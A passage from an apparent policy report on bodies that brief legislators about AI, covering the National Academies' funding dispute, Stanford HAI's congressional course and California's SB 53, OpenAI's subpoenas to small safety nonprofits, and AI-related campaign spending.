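McNutt denied the charge of bias in a *Wall Street Journal* article in March 2026. The Academies gave Comer's committee nearly 1,500 pages of records but refused to hand over minutes of the panel's closed meetings and staff discussions of members' possible conflicts of interest. They argued that these deliberations were privileged and protected by the First Amendment.

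The House Science Committee also received some records. In July it rejected what it called generalized claims of privilege and set a July 31 deadline, according to its *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation* (2026). Comer gave the Academies until September 11 and threatened a subpoena.

The dispute resembles Ted Cruz's demand for the Future of Privacy Forum's meeting records. Experts may speak less frankly if a hostile committee can read the minutes. But without the minutes, outsiders have to trust the Academies' own account of how a panel reached agreement, and the Republicans say they no longer do.

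### The threat to all federal funding

A separate dispute could do more financial damage. The Academies helped produce a manual on scientific evidence for federal judges, with a chapter on climate science. Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general called the chapter biased, and the Federal Judicial Center, which trains judges, removed it from its online version of the manual in February 2026. Contributors to the manual replied in an open letter that peer review of the chapter had been "extensive and rigorous". McNutt kept the chapter on the Academies' website.

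In May, 11 Republican members of Congress said the White House should consider cutting off the Academies' federal funding, AIP reported. On July 19, President Trump ordered officials to review the Academies' contracts and grants. "Our Taxpayers should not be funding Climate Fraud," he wrote (Clark 2026, *Trump threatens National Academies over climate work*).

The process Trump invoked, suspension and debarment, can bar an organization from new federal awards across the government. Agencies normally use it against contractors that commit fraud or fail to do their work. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026) argued that his complaint concerned ideology, not misconduct, and would be hard to defend in court, but that judges might not act soon enough to prevent lasting damage.

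The Academies have already made some concessions. Neil Shubin, an evolutionary biologist, succeeded McNutt as president of the Academy of Sciences around the start of July. By late August the climate chapter was no longer on the website, and the Academies had promised an independent review of how they had produced it. Comer suggested that the review would be a whitewash. The chapter may have had faults, but the Academies withdrew it only after the U.S. president had threatened their main source of income.

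### What the Academies have told Congress about AI

None of these complaints concerns AI, but debarment would cut off the money for AI studies along with everything else. In a law enacted in January 2021, Congress ordered the Academies to study AI's effect on work. The study gave legislators a careful account of what economists knew and did not know, but the Academies published it in November 2024, nearly four years after the law was enacted and two years after ChatGPT became available to the public.

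A second report, requested by the Biden administration and released in March 2025, dealt more directly with frontier AI risk. It examined whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The panel found that existing tools could help design simple things such as toxins, but could not design a new virus. That September, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to write the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not harm people, but the panel's finding needed updating within six months.

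In April 2026 the Academies held a two-day meeting on the security of AI systems, which AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026) listed among that week's events. The second House letter on climate research is dated the last day of the meeting.

A meeting can keep up with a fast-moving subject better than a report that takes years. But it gives legislators less to rely on, because the Academies' authority comes from a panel that has weighed the evidence and agreed on findings.

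### An order and a slow squeeze

The Wilson Center depended much less on federal money than the Academies do, but it collapsed much faster. The White House could remove its board and replace its president, and DOGE could take over its computers. The government has no such power over the Academies, so it has had to cancel grants, demand documents and threaten debarment. These measures take longer, and the Academies can contest some of them in court.

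The Academies' AI work would be harder to rescue than the Wilson Center's courses. Meridian could revive the courses with a few organizers, a room and experts willing to teach. Another nonprofit could hire the same scientists to write a report on AI and biological weapons, but it would not have the Academies' reputation or their established procedures for choosing and reviewing panels.

That reputation can suffer even if the Academies lose no contracts. In July the Science Committee's leaders advised policymakers to "carefully evaluate" the findings under inquiry until the Academies handed over every record. The advice concerned climate research, but legislators who accept it may be just as wary of the Academies' next report on AI.

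## Stanford University: a course, a state report and a closed research group

Few organizations that advise legislators are as well protected as Stanford University, which has tenured professors, its own lawyers and an endowment of more than $35 billion. Its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has taught congressional aides every summer since 2022, and HAI scholars helped write the report behind California's law on frontier AI. Even so, the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse on social media, lost most of its staff in 2024 after more than a year of subpoenas and lawsuits.

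### The course for congressional aides

HAI opened in March 2019 and held its first Congressional Boot Camp on AI in August 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2025). HAI flies House and Senate aides to California for three days of classes. In 2023 hundreds applied for 28 places, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in the newsletter *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023).

LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) used travel disclosures to count 24 aides at the course in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. With 25 in 2025 and 24 in 2026, the course has taught about 130 people, or less than 1% of House and Senate staff. Some of them have a great deal of influence over AI law. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has biographies of that year's group, which included Ted Cruz's national security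 adviser and Maria Cantwell's legislative director. Another participant handles AI for Jay Obernolte and was working on bills to override state AI laws.

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* requires applicants to be permanent staff, so Horizon's fellows cannot attend. The rule makes it more likely that what aides learn will stay in Congress, but it excludes the people offices often rely on for technical advice.

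In 2026 the aides spent an hour on each of several subjects, including data, chips, health care, robots, schools and energy, and toured a national laboratory. One session covered safety, mainly in machines such as driverless cars and aircraft. Others covered AI governance and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The student who moderated the session on agents had led development of Cybench, which tests how well AI models can hack. No session title mentioned biological weapons or loss of human control, although speakers may have raised them. The Wilson Center's former course, now at Meridian, covers frontier AI directly.

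### Who pays for the course

The course is cheap. LegiStorm's record of the first one, *group trip to Stanford, CA sponsored by Stanford University*, lists a travel cost of $51,349, or about $2,140 per aide. In 2025 Stanford told the House that the trip would cost an estimated $2,098 per aide and that it was the sole sponsor, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*. The actual cost for one aide was $1,702, according to Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025).

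House rules normally let a group that employs lobbyists pay for aides to attend only a one-day event, with a night or two of lodging. Universities are exempt from this limit, so Stanford can host aides for three nights.

In 2023 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI, paid most of the cost. Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, said his division took no corporate money, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of press coverage.

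HAI as a whole does take corporate money. In its 2025 annual report, Stanford HAI (2025) lists these sources of income:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and other income | $30.3 million | 83.5% |
| Endowment payouts | $4.6 million | 12.8% |
| Sponsored research | $1.4 million | 3.7% |

The first line combines individuals, foundations and companies, so readers cannot tell how much came from the technology industry. HAI also reported that its industry programs had secured $22 million, which may include money companies will pay over several years. HAI's donors include Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection.

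Travel for 25 aides costs about 0.15% of the $34.5 million that HAI spent that year, so HAI could easily run the course without the McGovern Foundation or any other single donor.

### The companies in the classroom

Companies can reach congressional aides without sponsoring the course, because HAI invites their executives to speak. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) named two who spoke that year, and later course programs list many more.

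| Year | Some of the speakers from companies |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta's chief ethicist; Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark; Google's James Manyika |
| 2025 | OpenAI's chief financial officer; policy executives from Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang; executives from Google DeepMind and Andreessen Horowitz |

Some of the professors have industry ties too. In 2026 the session on chips included Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer who is also a consulting chief scientist at the chipmaker TSMC. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who spoke on the last evening, chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet.

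Critics have complained about such ties since HAI began. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist, said in 2019 that Stanford was creating a forum "entirely controlled by Silicon Valley executives" that people would accept as a fair broker, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI Conference draws criticism for inviting former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*. John Etchemendy, then one of HAI's directors, replied that Poulson had given no proof of bias.

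Other critics looked at academic funding more generally. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined how large technology companies use research money to influence universities' events, decisions and choice of research questions. *Silicon Hill* (2020), published in the student magazine Stanford Politics, cited a study of AI professors at four universities, including Stanford. More than half of those who disclosed their funding had received some from large technology companies. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, examined 15 academics whom a congressman had invited to a discussion of AI. It found that all of them had some link to large technology companies, but acknowledged that some had criticized those companies.

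Etchemendy gave HAI's fullest answer in *On Independence and Influence* (2019). He wrote that HAI would seek money from many sources so that it did not depend on any one, and that no outsider would set its research agenda. He also argued that a fair discussion had to include technology companies as well as their critics, because the companies would do the most to determine AI's effects.

The course includes critics. Deborah Raji, who studies how AI systems fail the people they are used to judge, spoke on governance in 2026. So did Rob Reich, co-author of a book on where big technology companies went wrong. But the session on business had two investors and a Google DeepMind executive, with an HAI manager as moderator. The head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned for federal law to override state AI rules, spoke that day. Obernolte's aide, who was working on that question,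 was in the group.

No one has shown that a company chose a speaker or changed a lesson, but there is clearer evidence that Stanford has an interest of its own. HAI's leaders told the 2026 group that American leadership in AI required "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". HAI has campaigned since 2019 for a national AI research resource, a publicly funded supply of computing power and data for academics. The aides in the group included the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps decide how much public money universities get. The case for research funding may be good, but Stanford benefits if aides accept it.

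### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent disasters caused by the most powerful AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

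Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The same day, he announced that three academics would help the state to develop a different approach:

- Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of HAI
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley
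- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank

Li had opposed SB 1047 in a *Fortune* article that August.

### What the California report recommended

The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. It took no position on any bill. Its advice was based on the idea that governments should "trust but verify" what developers tell them about their models. Companies know far more than anyone else about how they test their models and what goes wrong, so the group wanted laws that would bring this information out.

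The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, and that they report serious incidents to the government, as airlines and drugmakers do. It also recommended laws to protect employees who report dangers, and to protect outside researchers from legal retaliation when they look for flaws in good faith. It advised legislators not to rely only on the computing power used in training to decide which companies a law covers, and to make sure the threshold can be updated.

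The group also argued that policy should anticipate AI harms that nobody has yet seen, just as people did not need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would cause enormous damage. In the final version, it added that since March, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons, and concerns about loss of control had grown too. ALEC's guide for legislators gives nearly the opposite advice.

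### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the final report, he added requirements for companies to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The 2025 report | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
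|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write, follow and publish one | Disclose more about safety practices | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Tell the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |
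| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Encourage independent testing and shield the testers | No required audit |
| Shutdown and liability | Ability to shut models down; lawsuits over disasters | No such recommendation | Neither, but fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |

SB 53 applies to developers whose models pass the 10²⁶-operation threshold, with the strictest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its definition of a catastrophic risk covers a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

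HAI calls the report a reference point for the debates that led to SB 53. The order of events supports this, and the legislature cited the working group in the law. Newsom had picked the group's leaders himself, so a bill that followed their advice was much easier for him to sign. The report probably influenced what the law contained, but it is harder to say whether California would have passed some law without it, because Wiener was already trying again to pass one before the group had published anything.

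SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, though the federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan would override laws of this kind.

### Li's company and its investors

While the legislature was debating SB 1047, Li was also starting World Labs, a company that builds AI models of three-dimensional space. In September 2024 it announced $230 million in funding. One of the main investors was Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned hard against SB 1047. Critics argued that Li's backers had a stake in the bill she opposed, and therefore in the advice Newsom had asked her to give.

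Li objected in *Fortune* that the bill would make developers who release their models openly fear liability for what others did with them, and that this would hurt university researchers and small companies. The working group's defense was that Li was one of three leaders, more than 20 scholars wrote the report, and the public could comment on the draft. World Labs' investors did not all agree about the bill, and one of them, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, supported it.

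The report's content is the best evidence against capture. A group serving opponents of regulation would be unlikely to urge mandatory disclosure or tell legislators to plan for dangers that had not yet appeared. The report left out liability for disasters, which investors and developers had strongly opposed, but Newsom had already vetoed that approach. His choice of an SB 1047 opponent to help replace the bill may have shaped the report more than any investor did.

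The conflict still poses a disclosure problem. Nvidia's investment arm also put money into World Labs. In August 2026 Li and Nvidia's Huang shared the stage at the congressional course's main dinner to discuss American leadership in innovation. The biographies given to the aides identify Li as the head of World Labs but do not mention its investors. Li is now HAI's founding director, and James Landay runs the institute. Cuéllar has returned to Stanford, and he, Li and Raji, a co-author of the report, all spoke at the 2026 course. Aides in Washington and legislators in Sacramento are therefore learning about AI from some of the same people.

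### The Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 with money from donors including the philanthropy of Craigslist creator Craig Newmark. Its researchers studied how people used online services for propaganda, fraud and child abuse, and shared their findings with companies, journalists and legislators.

In December 2023 the Observatory's David Thiel reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train AI image generators. The organization behind the collection took it offline. Few congressional offices could have done this work themselves, because it required technical skill, care to stay within the law and cooperation with child protection groups.

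The Observatory's work on elections and vaccines drew the attacks. In 2020 it and three other organizations formed the Election Integrity Partnership, whose analysts, many of them students, looked for false claims about voting. They reported some posts to social media platforms, which labeled, restricted or removed about 35% of the links they received. In 2021 a similar effort, the Virality Project, tracked claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

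### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, demanded the Observatory's records in March 2023 and subpoenaed Stanford in April. In May a conservative legal group, America First Legal, sued Stanford, Stamos and others on behalf of two people who said the projects had led platforms to suppress their posts.

Jordan's committee argued in a November 2023 report that federal officials had used universities to do what the First Amendment barred them from doing directly. Its best evidence was an email in which a member of the partnership at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wrote that they had set up the project at the request of the federal cybersecurity agency. Critics of the Virality Project pointed to a message to platforms that listed true stories of vaccine side effects among posts that could discourage vaccination. The complaint is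 serious because a university that helps companies judge true statements by their likely effect is doing more than correcting errors.

Stanford replied that the Observatory could not remove anything and that the platforms made their own decisions. The platforms left 65% of the reported links alone, which suggests they were deciding for themselves. Stanford also denied that the Virality Project had asked platforms to take down posts about side effects. Stamos said the election project filled a gap because the government lacked the legal authority to do such work itself.

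In June 2024, too late to help the Observatory, the Supreme Court rejected a related case against the federal government. The justices held that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown a strong enough link between officials' requests and the platforms' decisions. The Court did not decide whether the government's conduct was lawful.

### The end of the original group

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta, and had told other staff to look for other jobs. Jordan celebrated the news, saying "Free speech wins again!" Lawsuits and investigations had by then cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees.

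Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure. It said that the founding grants would soon run out, that the Observatory was looking for new funding, and that its work on child safety would continue under new leadership. Jeff Hancock, a tenured professor of communication, took over what remained, including a journal and a yearly research conference.

Both explanations can be true. Grants that began in 2019 would normally run out around 2024, and Stanford does not usually pay for such projects from its general budget. But donors have less reason to renew a grant when the recipient faces subpoenas, and staff have less reason to wait for a renewal. Stanford could also have paid a small research team for a few more years if it had thought the work important enough. Its endowment was thousands of times the Observatory's budget, although donors restrict how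 Stanford can spend much of it.

### What Stanford protected

Stanford paid for lawyers, which a small nonprofit might not have been able to afford, and the legal fight did not threaten the university's survival. Stanford also kept its professors, including Hancock, whose salary did not depend on the Observatory's grants. DiResta and most of the staff worked on contracts that Stanford could let expire, and DiResta moved to Georgetown University.

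The university could not protect its students from publicity, because congressional investigators obtained records of their work. It also could not remove the risks of studying the subject. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which had helped fund the Observatory's research, began canceling grants for work on misinformation. That October, Jordan again asked Stanford for records, this time about a meeting between foreign regulators of online speech and the university's Cyber Policy Center, the Observatory's parent.

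Some of the expertise moved to another part of the university. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who was a research scholar at the Observatory, is now a policy fellow at HAI and taught the 2026 congressional course's session on updating the law for AI. No session that year had online abuse or elections in its title, whereas the 2023 course included a lesson on deepfakes. The change may simply reflect what Congress wants to learn about.

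HAI has so far escaped this kind of attack, and it depends little on federal money. HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* describes how the institute kept funding researchers while federal agencies cut their grants. But the staff who organize its course lack tenure, as the Observatory's did, and endowment payouts cover only about 13% of HAI's spending. If gifts stopped, Stanford would again have to decide whether to pay for the work from its own funds.

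## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that press for AI safety laws

Stanford could afford lawyers when Congress and private litigants demanded the Internet Observatory's records. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, demanded documents from much smaller organizations. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, the company subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it.

Two of the seven, Encode and The Midas Project, explain AI to legislators and the public but also campaign for particular outcomes, and Encode lobbies for bills. Unlike NCSL or the Future of Privacy Forum, they do not present themselves as neutral. The pressure on them also came from a company they wanted regulated, not from a government or a donor.

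### Encode and The Midas Project

Encode began as a youth campaign and had three full-time employees in 2025. It helped draft SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Encode also reported $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses in a filing that the U.S. Senate (2025) posted in July. Lobbyists file these reports quarterly, so at that rate Encode would spend about $200,000 a year on federal lobbying.

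The Midas Project is smaller still. Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee, monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. He and the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog group, published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. More than 10,000 people signed an open letter he organized about the change. Johnston told Field (2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*) that the group took in less than $75,000 in 2024.

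Midas's best-known work on SB 53 came after the law took effect. In February 2026, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. OpenAI denied this.

### How the lawsuit reached them

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later left. In August 2024 he sued it in federal court, arguing that it had put business interests ahead of its commitment to benefit humanity. OpenAI was then planning to restructure its for-profit business. Several nonprofits opposed the plan because they feared the charity would lose control of the company and much of its value. Encode filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Johnston says neither he nor Midas took part in the case.

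In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and its board refused. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April, alleging that Musk had "made it his project to take down OpenAI". The company suspected, with some reason, that he had recruited allies. According to Fortune (2026), texts that a court unsealed in 2026 show that a week before the bid Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to consider joining it. The texts do not mention the nonprofits.

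In a federal lawsuit, lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and the other side must then ask the court to enforce the subpoena. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Encode's subpoena went to its corporate address, and a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On August 19 a process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while Johnston was away. OpenAI then emailed him two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for Midas.

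The other nonprofits that Field names are the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

### What OpenAI asked for

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted all nine requests in the subpoena to Calvin, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had made public. They fall into three groups:

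- Five concerned contacts with Musk or his associates, including any gifts to Encode and any part he had played in founding it. Two of these also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute.
- One concerned Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI.
- Three had no such limit. OpenAI wanted the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, and all documents about OpenAI's own governance. It also wanted "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

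The last of these matters most for legislators. It covered Calvin's private messages with members of the California legislature about SB 53, a bill still before them that would regulate OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its documents on SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and on another bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

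OpenAI's subpoena to Johnston asked for everything he had on the company's governance and investors, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said a full answer would have required listing every journalist, former employee and congressional office that Midas had spoken to about the restructuring. Ted Cruz's demand for the Future of Privacy Forum's records would have exposed legislators' conversations in much the same way, though Cruz was acting as a senator overseeing federal grants and OpenAI was a company seeking its critics' files.

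### OpenAI's explanation and the groups' answer

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He argued that questions were to be expected because Encode had joined the lawsuit voluntarily and had not fully disclosed its funding. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing the other groups, which he said had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary also described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

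Asking who pays for advocacy is reasonable. Merck's undisclosed payments to Women in Government damaged that group, and donor-advised funds still make it hard to tell who supports Horizon. In 2015, long before the lawsuit, Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven nonprofits.

Encode and Midas denied any such connection. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Johnston pointed out that Midas's public tax filing showed how little money it had: "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it." Both said they would have answered a simple question about Musk. OpenAI has published no evidence that he paid either group. After Musk lost the case, Calvin criticized the prospects of Musk's AI company in TIME's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, which would be odd for someone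 working on his behalf.

The dispute then shifted to why OpenAI had asked for so much more. Kwon said that "all" was standard legal language, which lawyers on each side expect to negotiate down. That is often true between large companies. But the SB 53 request covered every document about the bill and gave contact with Musk only as one example, so it sought information about the bill itself, not just Musk's involvement. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that Kwon's approach might suit a fight between corporate giants but was "really oppressive" when directed at nonprofits.

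Calvin believes that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating SB 53. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards. According to Calvin, one of those suggestions would have exempted any company that did evaluation work with the federal government from all the bill's requirements. If that description is fair, OpenAI supported a bill, but one that would have required little of companies like itself.

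The evidence on OpenAI's motive is mixed. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. But the Tech Oversight Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, had not reported receiving one by October 2025, so OpenAI does not seem to have pursued every critic. Its lawyers may have wanted evidence against Musk and also welcomed a chance to learn what the company's opponents were doing.

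Critics of the subpoenas included Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and added that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

### What the court said

No judge publicly ruled on whether OpenAI could have Encode's or Midas's files, but the court limited OpenAI's wider search for evidence. In August 2025 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let OpenAI's counterclaims go ahead but postponed them until after the trial of Musk's claims, according to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk after years of X trolling*. On August 29, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge had temporarily blocked further requests for evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it. The magistrate had earlier allowed some of this evidence-gathering but changed course "having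 seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting.

Calvin called this a rebuke of OpenAI's conduct in general. It undercuts the requests about the bid and Meta, but does not settle whether OpenAI could ask a nonprofit about its donors or its work on a bill.

Encode objected to the requests and withheld its private communications. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges, in which Encode's lawyers said Encode did not have some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Discovery, the period for gathering evidence, had closed by October, and Kwon wrote that this ended the matter.

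In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and his lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or address the company's theory about Musk's allies.

### The costs

Kwon published the subpoena to Calvin, so its wording and the existence of the subpoenas are beyond dispute. The evidence of the harm they caused is weaker.

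Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody has published a legal bill. Grimmelmann said that asking a court to cancel the subpoenas would cost about as much as complying with them, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

Johnston tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoenas arrived, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston is the only source for this, but it is plausible because insurers avoid customers who are already in a legal dispute.

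The subpoenas took up time and attention, though how much is hard to measure. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He kept quiet about the details for about two months, until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want to distract from the bill. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas drew attention away from the restructuring itself.

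Midas had relied on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Sources and legislators' aides may be less willing to talk to a group whose files a company can demand, though nobody has identified a source or legislator who stopped talking to either group. Concern has spread beyond the seven subpoenaed nonprofits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons that OpenAI's new structure has unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders.

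The subpoenas did not stop the groups' work. SB 53 became law that September, and Encode and Midas continued to criticize OpenAI. OpenAI achieved its main goal in October, when it completed its restructuring.

### Why size matters

The cost of answering a subpoena depends mainly on what the other side demands, not on how much the recipient can afford. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour and spends 60 hours reading documents, writing objections and negotiating. The bill would be $30,000, which is within the range Calvin gave. The table compares this bill with the budgets of three organizations that work on AI policy.

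| Organization | Yearly budget | $30,000 as a share | Bill that would take the same share as Midas's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Under $75,000 (2024 income) | At least 40% | $30,000 |
| Horizon Institute | $5.2 million (2024 spending) | 0.6% | About $2.1 million |
| Stanford HAI | $34.5 million (2025 spending) | 0.09% | About $13.8 million |

A larger organization would have more documents to search, so its bill would probably be higher, but Horizon's would not be 70 times higher, nor HAI's 460 times higher.

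Before the subpoenas, Johnston wrote in a comment on the charity funding site Manifund that Midas had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for about a year. A $30,000 bill would have left $20,000, enough for less than five months.

A small group also has less staff time to spare than a university, which can give a subpoena to its legal department. If collecting the documents took one person two weeks, all of Midas's work would stop during that time, and Encode would lose a third of its staff time. The person at Encode most likely to handle the subpoena was its general counsel, who was also working on SB 53.

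A small group can reduce the burden of a subpoena by refusing some of its requests. Johnston learned from lawyers that the requests were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. But he first had to find the lawyers, and OpenAI could have asked a court to order him to comply. A less experienced founder might have handed over the files or stopped criticizing OpenAI.

### Political spending on AI law

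Companies and investors were also putting money into elections. In August 2025, the month the first subpoenas arrived, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC. Such committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Joe Lonsdale, another early backer, had attacked the Future of Privacy Forum that February. Leading the Future supports one national policy on AI instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI models and was running for Congress.

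Its affiliated education group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national policy. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization, a type of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities and does not have to publish its donors' names, the kind of information OpenAI had demanded from Encode.

| Side | Organization | Money |
|---|---|---|
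| Industry | Leading the Future | $125 million raised by January 2026, by its own count |
| Industry | Meta's political committees | About $65 million planned for state races, reported in February 2026 |
| Safety | Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, toward a goal of at least $50 million |

These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so they are minimums for the industry's committees and Public First Action. Leading the Future's $125 million alone is more than 1,600 times The Midas Project's 2024 budget.

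Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. It can answer an advertising campaign in a way that Encode cannot. Neither Public First nor the committees on the other side brief legislators on how models work, so their influence on legislators' understanding is indirect. For example, a member who has watched a committee spend heavily against Bores may decide that meeting with a safety group is not worth the trouble.

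Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and competes directly with OpenAI, now openly pays for part of the campaign for AI safety laws. Its money went to Public First Action, not to Encode or Midas.

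## What legislators know about frontier AI risk, and what briefings change

Campaign money can change a legislator's vote on an AI law without teaching the legislator anything about AI. Researchers have run good experiments on whether briefings change what legislators do, but those experiments covered subjects such as veterans' benefits and child welfare. Nobody seems to have run one on frontier AI or published a test of what legislators know about it.

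A legislator who votes on a frontier AI bill could understand three separate things:

- what current models can do, for example whether one can break into a company's network without human help
- how severe harm could arise, such as the steps between a model's advice and a working biological weapon
- what a policy would cost and achieve, such as whether companies would report incidents honestly and who would read the reports

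Legislators may understand what AI can do without understanding how to regulate it, or the reverse. A member may have watched a model hack a test network and still not know whether licensing developers would help. Another may know from banking or nuclear power how licensing works, but their knowledge of AI may be two years out of date.

### Surveys and interviews

Polls of legislators and their staff have mostly asked for opinions. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, 57% favored a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). An aide could choose that answer without being able to name any state's AI law.

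On March 2, 2026, pollsters asked Ohio's 132 state legislators six questions about AI, and 40 answered anonymously. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more, and 39% about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Among Democrats, 73% preferred federal regulation and 7% state regulation, compared with 28% and 40% of Republicans. These percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans responding, in which case each Democrat's answer accounted for about 7 percentage points. The undecided answers are also hard to interpret, because a well-informed legislator could be unsure about AI in schools.

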